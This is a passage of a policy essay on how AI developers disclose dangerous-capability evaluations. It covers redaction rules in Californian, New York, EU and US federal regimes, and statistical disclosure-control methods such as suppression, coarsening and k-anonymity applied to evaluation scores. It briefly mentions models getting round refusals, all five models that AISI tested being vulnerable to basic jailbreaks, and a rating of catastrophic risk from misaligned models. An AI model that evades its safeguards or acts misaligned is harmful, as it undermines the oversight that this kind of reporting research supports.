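If a model passes a test, readers should be fairly sure that it has the capability even if they know nothing about the testers' methods, but they can't interpret a failure without knowing which kind of test it was. A developer that claims its model can't do something therefore needs to publish more about how hard it tried to get the model to succeed: the hours spent, the tools provided, the number of attempts and how often the model refused.

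A claim that a model has a dangerous capability can also be wrong, for instance if the test questions leaked into its training data. That mistake usually leads to unnecessary safeguards, whereas a false claim that the model lacks the capability can lead to its release without safeguards it needs.

The difficulty of the test matters too, because failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability, while passing a hard one is good evidence that it has it. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers lose their best way of ruling a capability out. Stein-Perlman thought this was already happening in 2025. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, implying that they could not yet do so. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of four tests, and OpenAI thought the remaining one was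 close to saturation. The company didn't explain why these results counted as evidence that the model was still below the threshold, or what results would have persuaded it otherwise.

Claims that a model lacks a capability can also go out of date, because users keep finding better ways to use the model after its release. STREAM asks developers to predict how far performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model.

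### Scores with and without safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may mean that a model doesn't know the answers or that it declined to give them. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions about stage A and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. Its score is 24%, but it is right on 80% of the questions it answers, and someone who found a way around the refusals might get similar accuracy on the rest.

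*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing a model both with and without its safeguards and reporting the results separately. Testing without safeguards estimates the capabilities an attacker could gain by stealing the model or defeating its protections, while testing with them gives an idea of how well those protections work.

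The researchers showed the difference between a model's knowledge and its safeguards by testing four models that were then current. To estimate knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer almost every time. To test the safeguards, they had a model rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while o1 and the other two models complied with only 10% to 15%. A report that gave only the knowledge scores would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky.

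These percentages are rough because they come from only 39 requests, and Bowen and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not an assessment of the models. Companies keep versions without safeguards private, so the researchers could not test them, and the multiple-choice scores are only a lower bound on the models' knowledge.

Capability and refusal results are more useful together for deciding what to do. If a model has a dangerous capability but reliably refuses to use it, the developer may be able to offer it through a monitored service, but should not let people download it and should work hard to prevent its theft. A model that lacks the capability but complies with every dangerous request may be safe to release today, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model.

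A reader who sees a single low score needs to know whether it is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that it reliably refuses to use it. One objection is that a developer needs only one of these to argue that a model is safe, since refusal hardly matters if the model lacks the capability, and hidden knowledge may not matter if the model refuses reliably. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other result still helps people plan for later models and for the failure of safeguards. The objection has some force for deciding on a release, but much less for reporting results.

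Another objection is that keeping a version without safeguards is dangerous because someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can deal with this.

Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, possibly because the training that removed the refusals also impaired the model. Developers should therefore label both scores clearly and not assume that the version without safeguards gives the worst case. In early 2025, the labels were often vague. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused, and some models Meta described as having no guardrails still refused requests.

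Publishing both scores for several models could show attackers which one has the weakest protection. Where that is a concern, Bowen and colleagues would accept publicly stating only whether each model crossed a threshold and sending the details to a government institute.

### Publication and redaction in law

STREAM is voluntary, and the main laws on advanced AI require developers to publish much less than it recommends. But the laws set rules on what a developer may hide.

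California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

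A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

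Under these rules, North and South would both have to explain their redactions. South would struggle to claim that public safety required it to hide a short and uninformative test. North could truthfully cite public safety, but its conclusion that the model gives little help might be a misleading statement, and the unredacted document would still exist if the attorney general asked to see it.

The Act requires only summaries, though, so a company can more easily avoid the issue by writing a summary that never mentions the number of questions. Arguably, it then has no redaction to justify. The duty to explain works best when a company cuts a long internal document for publication, and does much less when the company writes the document for the public in the first place.

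New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in early 2026. The original bill would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The amended Act mostly follows California's SB 53 instead, including on redaction, so developers that already comply with SB 53 will probably not have to publish much more about their evaluations.

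Under European Union law, the regulator receives much more information than the public. The AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least its chapter on safety, but Meta refused.

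Under the Code, a developer gives a full model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify the decision that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to the information about what would change a developer's mind, which STREAM found in none of the three public reports. The developer publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

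The European arrangement suits details that are both important and hazardous, because officials can check them without attackers seeing them. But the public sees harmless details, such as sample sizes, only if the developer chooses to include them in its summary.

### The unpublished federal framework

In 2026, the United States government kept its rules for evaluating AI models secret. On June 2, President Trump ordered officials to produce a framework within 60 days for reviewing advanced models before release. According to the Center for AI Safety, companies can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government tests of its cybersecurity capabilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on August 4 officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and had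 no plans to show it to anyone else.

The June order classified the threshold that determines which models the review covers, but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Sources still leaked some of the contents to Axios. For its *Scoop* (2026), they described a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either. The framework initially excluded models that anyone can download, though the Center for AI Safety notes an August 12 report that the White House planned to include them once they became capable enough.

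Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It is also unclear how voluntary the rules are. Forlini describes how, in June, the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

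The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the government is in effect choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

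Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page in a refusal sent on October 30. One record was the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another was a draft executive order, which the government cited as its record of the framework's legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in the documents it reviewed.

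Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The list of partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists. The June order also called for a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, and the benchmark questions would be less useful if developers could train on them. But the framework's seven pages are probably not all equally sensitive. Outsiders could learn who decides, how long the review takes and what happens when a model does badly without learning anything about how to attack a computer.

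The government may be publishing fewer of its own test results. Senator Budd's June *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its findings. If so, a developer could announce that its model had completed the federal review, and the public could not tell what the government had tested or whether the model had done well.

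## Suppression: withholding items, scores and names

The secret federal framework is an extreme case of suppression, which statistical agencies usually apply to single cells of a table. They replace a few numbers with a letter such as D and publish the rest unchanged. But readers can often work out a missing number from the others, and can sometimes learn something from the fact that it was withheld.

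### How agencies decide what to hide

The simplest test is a minimum number of respondents per cell. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a handbook by statisticians from several US agencies, some agencies require at least five and others at least three. Two respondents are too few for business totals, as the two bakeries showed. British guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), allows different solutions for different datasets.

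A table cell can also reveal too much when everyone in it has a similar value. The Social Security Administration's rules forbade any table that would let readers place a person's monthly benefit within a $50 interval. In one of the committee's examples, a county's only two beneficiaries both receive between $40 and $59, so anyone who knows that a neighbour there gets benefits also learns roughly how much.

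A minimum count does little to protect a large firm that shares a cell with many small ones, because the total is close to the large firm's own figure. Under the dominance rule, an agency hides a total if the n largest contributors account for at least k percent of it. With n = 1 and k = 75, the agency would hide the combined revenue of ten bakeries if one of them earned at least three quarters of it.

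The p-percent rule is a more direct test of how closely a competitor could estimate the largest firm's figure. Suppose four bakeries take 500, 300, 30 and 20, and the agency publishes the total of 850. The owner of the second-largest subtracts her own 300, which leaves 550 for the other three. The rule assumes she can guess the small shops' takings only to within 100%, so she might put their combined 50 anywhere from 0 to 100. Her estimate for the largest bakery then lies between 450 and 550, within 10% of the truth. The agency hides the total if

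T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁,

where T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions. Here the left side is 50. If p is 20, the right side is 100, and the agency hides the total. A variant called the pq rule allows for better-informed competitors. If the owner could guess the small shops' takings to within 50%, her estimate would lie between 475 and 525.

According to *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the same handbook, agencies may publish which rule they use but should keep the value of p secret. For example, a reader might work out from the rest of a table that a hidden total lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the agency chose which cells to withhold so as to leave a margin of exactly 20% on either side, they can work out that the total is 100.

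The minimum count is the only one of these rules that carries over directly to AI evaluation, where it can protect participants. If two chemists rate a model's help and the report gives their average, each can calculate the other's rating. The dominance and p-percent rules are designed for cases where the total is harmless and one contributor's share is secret, but an evaluator may need to hide the total score. Evaluators therefore have to judge which scores are hazardous, though they can borrow the idea behind the p-percent rule, that a hidden number is safe only if readers can't estimate it too closely.

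### Why hiding one number is rarely enough

In this invented example, an evaluator gives two models 50 questions at each of three stages and counts the correct answers.

| Model | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 41 | 30 | 83 |
| B | 9 | 15 | 28 | 52 |
| Both | 21 | 56 | 58 | 135 |

The evaluator decides that A's 41 is too hazardous to publish. Blacking out that cell alone doesn't hide the score, because a reader can subtract A's other scores from its total (83 − 12 − 30 = 41) or B's score from the column total (56 − 15 = 41). The evaluator must also hide another score in the same row, another in the same column, and a fourth to protect those two. Withholding harmless values to protect a sensitive one is called complementary suppression.

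| Model | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | hidden | hidden | 83 |
| B | 9 | hidden | hidden | 52 |
| Both | 21 | 56 | 58 | 135 |

A reader can still work out that A's two hidden scores add up to 71. Neither can exceed 50, so A scored between 21 and 50 at stage two. The other totals don't narrow this range. A reader who didn't know the number of questions could only place the score between 13 and 56. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, similarly shows that answers that are safe when the hidden values have no limits can become unsafe when people know the values are limited to a certain range. STREAM requires developers to state the number of questions, so readers of a good report will usually know the limits.

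Whether a range of 21 to 50 is wide enough depends on what an attacker wants to know. The range hides whether A is nearly perfect at stage two or fairly weak. But if the evaluator had publicly set 20 as the score at which a model becomes worrying, anyone could tell that A had exceeded it.

The choice of which harmless scores to hide also matters. If the evaluator had hidden stages one and two, readers could have placed A's stage-two score between 32 and 50. B's hidden scores would have added up to only 24, so A must have given at least 32 of the 56 correct answers at stage two.

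A simpler solution is to drop the bottom row, since few readers need the sum of two models' scores. The evaluator could then publish all of B's scores and hide only A's at stages two and three. The range for A would still be 21 to 50, but readers could now tell that A scored higher than B at stage two, which they can't tell from the table with four gaps. If the evaluator also dropped A's total, it would need to hide only the 41, but the total is often the number readers most want.

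In larger tables, even two gaps in every affected row and column may not be enough. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology shows this with an invented table of four counties and four levels of education, in which nine of the 16 cells are blank. The first two rows total 75 and their published cells total 50, so their five hidden cells must total 25. The two middle columns total 65 and their published cells total 41, so their four hidden cells must total 24. Those four are among the five hidden cells in the first two rows, so the fifth must be 1. The committee's corrected version also hides nine cells, but in a different pattern.

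Agencies catch such mistakes with linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values each hidden cell could have, given everything published. If the two values are equal or too close together, the agency has to hide something else. An evaluator with a dozen scores could run the same check in a spreadsheet.

Suppression can keep an agency from publishing much of its data. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) examines the main US census of jobs and wages, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every quarter. The Bureau suppresses about 60% of its roughly 3.6 million statistics. This suppression protects only against someone who adds and subtracts the published figures and has no outside information. The 2026 order that put noise infusion in dispute at the US census also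 makes suppression a last resort.

An evaluation report contains far fewer numbers, so its authors can choose by hand which ones to withhold, and they can often avoid most of these gaps by leaving out unnecessary totals. But they have less protection against outside information, because other people can test the same models.

### Calculating a hidden score from another report

Suppose that in spring a developer publishes model A's total score, 83 out of 150, but keeps the score for each stage secret. By autumn it has stopped using the stage-two questions. To let readers compare its new model with A, it also publishes A's score on the remaining 100 questions, which is 42. Anyone with both reports can subtract 42 from 83 to get A's stage-two score, 41 out of 50. Neither report contains that score, so a reviewer who checked each report on its own would miss the leak.

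The same thing can happen when a developer reports an improvement. "The new model scored 45 at stage two, four more than its predecessor" reveals the predecessor's score, which the developer may have withheld a year earlier and forgotten about.

One organisation can also undo another's suppression. In the table with four gaps, suppose B's developer later announces that B scored 15 at stage two, which is harmless on its own. A reader can subtract this from 56 to get the rival model A's score of 41, and then work out the other two gaps.

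Webb and colleagues count 54 owners of the quarterly American labour data: the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. Each owner can publish its own part under its own laws and policies, so one state's release, combined with the Bureau's, could expose figures that the Bureau had suppressed to protect another state.

The National Academies warn that traditional measures of disclosure risk generally don't account for what several releases reveal together. They suggest a coordinating body to ensure agencies use compatible methods. *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice* (Lin and Slavković, July 2026) adds that AI automates much of the work of linking releases and reconstructing what they leave out. Evaluators should probably no longer count on the protection that the labour of comparing hundreds of documents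 once gave.

An agency that publishes regularly can decide in advance which figures to leave out and keep to that choice, so that a number hidden in March doesn't appear in June. Evaluators could similarly hide the same stages in every report. They could also keep a private list of withheld values and check each new report, blog post and chart against it. An outside evaluator that tests the same model would at least need to know which values are on the list.

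The pattern of a model's scores across stages can stay sensitive even after newer models overtake it. If stage two was the obstacle until model A overcame it, an attacker with a newer model may still want to know that.

### What readers can infer from silence

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 findings over several years, and 20 of them are hazardous. It withholds details for 90% of the hazardous findings and, for reasons such as trade secrecy, for 10% of the rest.

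| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail withheld | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Detail published | 2 | 72 | 74 |

Before seeing a report, a reader who knows these rates would put the chance that a finding is hazardous at 20%. If the report omits the detail, the chance rises to 18 out of 26, or 69%. If the report includes it, the chance falls to about 3%.

The evaluator can make gaps less informative by withholding more harmless detail. If it withheld half of the harmless findings, a gap would mean a 31% chance of a hazard. If it withheld 90% of them, the chance would stay at 20%, so readers would learn nothing from the gap. However, honest readers would lose the detail of 72 harmless findings.

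When readers can't tell commercial redactions from safety redactions, it is harder for them to infer that a missing passage describes a dangerous result. Explaining each redaction, as Anthropic promises to do and California's law requires, removes that protection, because a label such as "withheld for public safety" makes the inference easy. The explanations still seem worth having, because without them a developer can hide a weak test as easily as a dangerous result.

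An attacker gains more from a gap in a report the more precisely it points to something. Knowing only that some finding about a model is probably hazardous gives an attacker little help in causing harm. But if a report gives scores for stages one, three and four and omits stage two, an attacker has a good idea where to look. Withholding all four scores would avoid this, but readers would learn less.

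### Refusing without looking at the answer

Computer scientists met this problem in databases that answer questions automatically. A program refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a secret. In an example that Shmatikov credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the program refuses. If the largest were 7, the program could have answered safely, because the user wouldn't know which of the three it was. The answer would reveal a secret only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals that they are.

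A refusal can also reveal a secret when combined with a later answer. Suppose three secret scores lie between 0 and 100, and the program must not let anyone work out a score to within one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so the user infers that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third as 50. The second score can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50. The program answered the second question because it did not account for what its refusal had revealed.

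Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing in 2005. The program decides whether to refuse by using only the questions and answers the user has already seen, without looking at the secret data. In the strictest version, it considers every set of numbers that fits the earlier answers and refuses if the new answer would reveal a secret for any of them. After giving the sum of three numbers as 15, it always refuses to give the largest, because all three could be 5 and the answer would then reveal them. The user could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it.

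The drawback is that the program refuses many questions it could have answered safely. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the program works out exactly what each refusal reveals and accounts for that in later decisions.

Governments use the same principle when they "neither confirm nor deny" something. Suppose a journalist asks an intelligence agency whether a certain person works for it. If the agency says no whenever that is true, people will take a refusal to answer as a yes. Refusing to answer protects the agency's staff only if the agency does so for everyone, including people with no connection to it.

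An evaluator can follow the principle by deciding what to publish before running the test. It might announce that it will publish every model's total score but no stage scores. Readers then learn nothing from the missing stage scores, because they would have been missing whatever the results were. Unlike an agency that has to keep p secret, the evaluator can safely publish its whole rule, since the rule doesn't depend on the hidden scores.

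Such a rule is hard to keep when the news is good, because a developer whose model does badly at every stage will want to publish the full table to reassure people. If it does, readers will have reason to worry the next time it withholds the table.

### Industry guidance that depends on the result

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biological evaluations sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts, and for the few parties directly responsible for managing the risk. Eight of them, including the names of the models tested, the sample tasks and the main findings, may move to a different tier depending on the results. The guidance also lets evaluators wait for the results before deciding how specifically to describe the branch of biology tested and the people who took part.

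Most of this withholding fails the standard of simulatable auditing. If an evaluator normally names the branch of biology and one year writes only "biology", regular readers can guess that it found something there.

A good defence of the Forum's approach is that a fixed rule withholds too much or publishes too much. In the example with 100 findings, an evaluator that ignored the results would have to withhold the detail of all 80 harmless findings or publish the detail of all 20 hazardous ones. A rule that always withheld stage scores would also deprive readers of detail when they most need it, which is when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability.

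Developers can avoid much of this conflict by letting the amount of detail depend on a result they publish anyway. For example, a developer could promise to publish stage scores for any model it rates as low risk and only the total for any model it rates as high risk. Once it announces a high rating, readers expect the stage scores to be missing and learn nothing more from their absence. The Forum suggests that evaluators might share only the overall risk level after a model crosses a threshold, which would pass the test if they did so every time.

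The promise can't cover every case, because an evaluator may find a serious weakness in a model with a low rating and have to withhold more than usual. The evaluator could make such exceptions less conspicuous by publishing every model's results on a fixed schedule at a fixed level of detail, then adding the rest after developers have had time to fix any problems.

### Withholding a model's name

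The Frontier Model Forum's advice on naming models is not entirely consistent. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside experts can then help to reduce the risk. But it also advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. An evaluator that finds such a weakness in a publicly available model could cite this advice to justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

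If the evaluator withholds one model's name, it may have to withhold others too. Suppose it tests the newest models of five companies and names four of them. Anyone who knows which companies took part can identify the fifth, just as a reader can work out a missing number from the total and the other numbers. Calling all five models by letters, V to Z, prevents this.

Readers may still be able to identify a model by its scores. If the report states that model X scored 71.3% on a public benchmark, and only one company has published that figure for its model, X is no longer anonymous. The Forum recommends reporting results from public benchmarks in full, so an evaluator that follows this advice could reveal the names it meant to withhold. To avoid this, the evaluator could put the public benchmark results in a separate document that names the models, and leave them out of the anonymous one.

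### Redacted sample questions

Text is harder to check than a table, because nobody can list everything a reader might use to fill a gap. STREAM requires developers who redact a sample question to leave enough to show how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question that asks for a detailed laboratory protocol in four parts, with the key terms blacked out. In the answer, labels replace the sensitive passages. One stands for four steps totalling about 600 words, and another for three safety procedures totalling about 450. A note adds that the question is at the 54th percentile of difficulty for the test and that the amount of technical detail is typical.

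Readers can see from this that the test calls for long written answers, and how much detail a good answer contains. They can also see that the question assumes access to a high-containment laboratory, which would make it an odd test for a threat model about amateurs with $15,000.

Readers can't tell whether the answer is correct, or how hard the question is in absolute terms. A question at the 54th percentile of an easy test is still easy. The percentile shows only that the developer hasn't picked an unusually hard or easy example from the test. To judge the test as a whole, readers have to look at human scores. The note also omits whether the question is typical in its relevance to the threat, which STREAM requires for full marks.

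An attacker could study the labels instead. The question labels the blacked-out organism only as a pathogen, but the answer labels it as a virus. This example is invented, so nothing has leaked, but the same slip in a real report could matter. If a blank could stand for any of 40 things, a careless label rules out 25 of them, and a clue elsewhere in the text fits only three of the remaining 15, the attacker has just those three left to consider. Even the number of steps and words might help someone recognise the published paper that an answer came from.

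A developer can reduce these risks by using the same plain label for every gap, and by giving the typical answer length for the whole test instead of for one question. It can also test its redaction by having specialists who haven't seen the original, or a language model, try to fill the gaps. If they often succeed, the developer has to remove more. If they fail, someone else might still be able to fill them. This test is roughly like the check that agencies run on their tables.

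### Invented substitutes

The developer could instead publish a harmless question written for the purpose. If the real test is about finding faults in laboratory procedures, the developer might describe a baker whose loaves rise normally and then collapse in the oven, give the recipe and timings, and ask which of five changes would help. Readers could try a complete question, see the answer, and judge whether the marking was fair.

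A substitute can still reveal details of a real question if its author makes it by editing that question. The National Academies describe a similar problem with synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones. Some methods generate certain artificial records only when particular combinations exist in the confidential data, so an artificial record can reveal a real one. If an author only replaces the dangerous nouns in a question with harmless ones, a specialist may recognise the procedure and put the nouns back. It is safer to write the substitute from a general description of the skill being tested, such as "find the step that explains this failure".

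The bigger problem is that a substitute question isn't evidence of what is in the real test, since a developer with a poor test could still write an excellent sample. The developer could show that the substitutes are comparable to the real questions by giving both to the same people and publishing the scores. If thirty graduates got 40% of the real questions right and 75% of the substitutes, readers would know that the substitutes were too easy. Similar scores would suggest that the two sets were equally difficult, but not that the real questions were relevant to the threat.

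A good substitute question is probably more useful to most readers than a heavily redacted original, because it shows what the model had to do. The redacted original is better evidence that the test contained the kind of question the developer describes, especially if someone outside the company chose it at random. A developer could publish one of each. Some tests contain questions that are harmless on their own, and printing one of those in full may be better still, as long as the developer states how it compares with the rest of the test in difficulty and relevance.

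## Coarsening: reporting in ranges, groups and categories

An evaluator who doesn't want to publish a score of 41 out of 50 can report "between 30 and 50" instead of omitting the score. American agencies have long coarsened their figures, though usually alongside other methods, as Mather notes in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?*. The 2026 order on census noise now makes coarsening the preferred method. Top-coding, a less familiar form, replaces every value above a limit with "the limit or more". It is used for incomes, for example, because very high incomes are rare enough to identify the people who earn them.

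Each form of coarsening has a counterpart in evaluation reports.

| Method | At a statistical agency | In an evaluation report |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 1,283 residents become 1,300 | A score of 83% becomes "about 80%" |
| Ranges | An income of $40,000 to $49,999 | "Low" risk, or "threshold not crossed" |
| Aggregation | Several towns become one county | One average for several tasks, or for several unnamed models |
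| Top-coding | An income of "$250,000 or more" | A score of "90% or more" |

### How much precision readers lose

Readers lose little when an evaluator reports a range instead of an exact score, if the test wasn't very precise to begin with. In ISED's example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval already runs from 74% to 89%. If the evaluator publishes only that the score was between 80 and 89, a cautious reader has to allow for a true success rate as low as 71%, which is consistent with a score of 80, or as high as 94%, which is consistent with a score of 89. The reader's range grows from 15 points to 23. The band also groups the model with the rival model in ISED's example, which scored 87. This is reasonable because the gap between them may be due to chance.

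Bands can exaggerate differences too. Models that score 79 and 80 are practically equal but fall on either side of a boundary.

Reporting scores in bands loses much more precision on a long test. If a model answers 830 of 1,000 questions correctly, the confidence interval is only 81% to 85%, and a ten-point band would lose most of that precision. A reasonable rule of thumb is to make the band no wider than the confidence interval.

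An evaluator who publishes a band also has to coarsen the confidence interval, because anyone who knows the formula could work out the exact score from the usual interval, which STREAM asks evaluators to report. On a 100-question test, for example, only a score of 83 produces an interval of 74% to 89%. A score of 82 gives 73% to 88%, and 84 gives 76% to 90%. The evaluator could instead publish the wider range of 71% to 94%, which covers every score in the band.

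A narrow band withholds little information from any reader, including an attacker. Someone who wants to know whether a model is good at stage A learns nearly as much from "80 to 89" as from "83", so a band this narrow does little to protect a hazardous finding.

Rounding is more useful against subtraction. In the earlier example of two reports published months apart, a reader could subtract 42 from 83 to get a hidden stage-two score of 41 out of 50. If the developer had rounded both published scores to the nearest ten, the reader would have seen 80 and 40, and could only have placed the hidden score between 31 and 49.

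### Vague statements that combine

Suppose a developer reports that a new model scored between 40 and 60 on a 100-question test, then writes in a blog post that it did at least 1.25 times as well as its predecessor, which scored 44. Since 1.25 × 44 is 55, readers now know that the new model scored between 55 and 60. If someone at the company then says at a conference that the new model more than doubled an even older model's score of 28, readers can narrow the range to between 57 and 60.

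Bands with different boundaries cause the same problem. If a second report puts the model between 55 and 75, the overlap with the first band is again 55 to 60.

A developer can prevent this by using the same boundaries everywhere and calculating every comparison from the published band instead of the hidden score. A band of 40 to 60 is between 0.9 and 1.4 times the older model's 44, so the blog post could state only that range. The drawback is that the developer could no longer tell readers that the new model was better, even though it was.

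### Averages and ceilings

Reporting an average over several tasks can conceal which task worries the evaluator, but it may also conceal why. In the earlier table, a person has to complete all four stages, and the chance of doing so rose from 6% with web search only to 28% with the model. The average success rate across the stages rose from 60% to 73%, which looks like a moderate improvement.

The chance of finishing the whole project is a better figure to publish because it shows the size of the danger without revealing which stage was the bottleneck. To give more detail, an evaluator could group the stages in pairs. Success on the first two together rose from 12% to 51%, and on the last two from 53% to 54%. This would show readers that nearly all the help comes early in the project. An attacker would learn this too, but not which of the first two stages had become easier.

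Top-coding transfers less well to capability evaluations. Agencies can withhold the exact values of the highest incomes because most users of the data care more about everyone else, but readers of an evaluation usually care most about the highest scores. A ceiling is easier to justify if knowing the exact score above it would not change what anyone does. For example, if a score of 90% triggers a developer's strictest safeguards, the public may not need to know whether the model scored 92% or 98%.

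Some ceilings come from the test's limits rather than a decision to withhold results. METR measures, among other things, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder reported that METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours, because only five of the 228 tasks in its test are that long. As with top-coded incomes, readers can't tell a model that manages 20-hour tasks from one that manages 100-hour tasks.

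### Unnamed models and k-anonymity

The computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced k-anonymity, a formal standard for coarsening individual records, in 1998. It requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on all the facts an outsider might already know. For example, exact ages and degree subjects might identify six people in an uplift trial, so an evaluator publishing their results groups ages into ranges and subjects into broader fields.

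| Age | Degree | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | Science | Yes |
| 20 to 29 | Science | No |
| 20 to 29 | Science | No |
| 30 to 39 | Arts | No |
| 30 to 39 | Arts | No |
| 30 to 39 | Arts | No |

This table is 3-anonymous, because each combination of age and degree appears three times. A reader who knows that a 24-year-old chemist took part can't tell whether that person succeeded, but can tell that a 34-year-old historian who took part failed, because everyone in that group did. A later refinement called ℓ-diversity addresses this by requiring each group to contain at least ℓ different outcomes.

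The standard helps protect participants, and evaluators can also apply it to models they don't name. Outsiders know when each model came out, who made it and whether anyone can download it. If a report describes an unnamed model as "downloadable, released in March" and only one model fits, readers can identify it. To reach k = 3, the evaluator would have to describe the model loosely enough that at least three models fit.

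When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models in May 2024, it identified them by colour instead of name. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The colour labels had the same weakness for that finding as the table above, because an attacker didn't need to know which model was which and could reasonably guess that other leading models of the time were vulnerable too. The labels gave more protection for results that differed between models.

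AISI later published results for much larger groups of models. Until late 2025, it had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of testing. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI had tested more than 30 models and presented aggregated results to illustrate high-level trends.

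Trends work well for showing governments and the public how fast the technology is moving. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because a group's average can rise gradually while one model improves sharply. Trends can also reveal which model got a score. If a chart shows the best score each month and only one leading model came out in June, readers can tell that the June score belongs to that model.

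In 2026 AISI also published results for named models. For example, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

### Risk levels without boundaries

Anthropic's risk reports sum up each kind of risk in a word or two. In August 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. Readers of a range know where it begins and ends, but Mowshowitz complained that "very low", "low" and "medium" had no strict definitions. He would have been inclined to call the risk medium. He also noted that Anthropic had changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low" in retrospect. Without published boundaries, readers can't tell how much the risk changed or what evidence would raise the rating another level.

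Simple ratings also draw attention away from findings that may deserve it more. Most news coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The publication considered the missing filters more serious. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in the same report, but nobody outside the company would have known about them if it had published only the ratings.

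Developers could make their ratings more informative, without helping attackers much, by attaching a rough probability to each rating word or at least giving an example of evidence that would change the rating.

### The acceleration of 1.97

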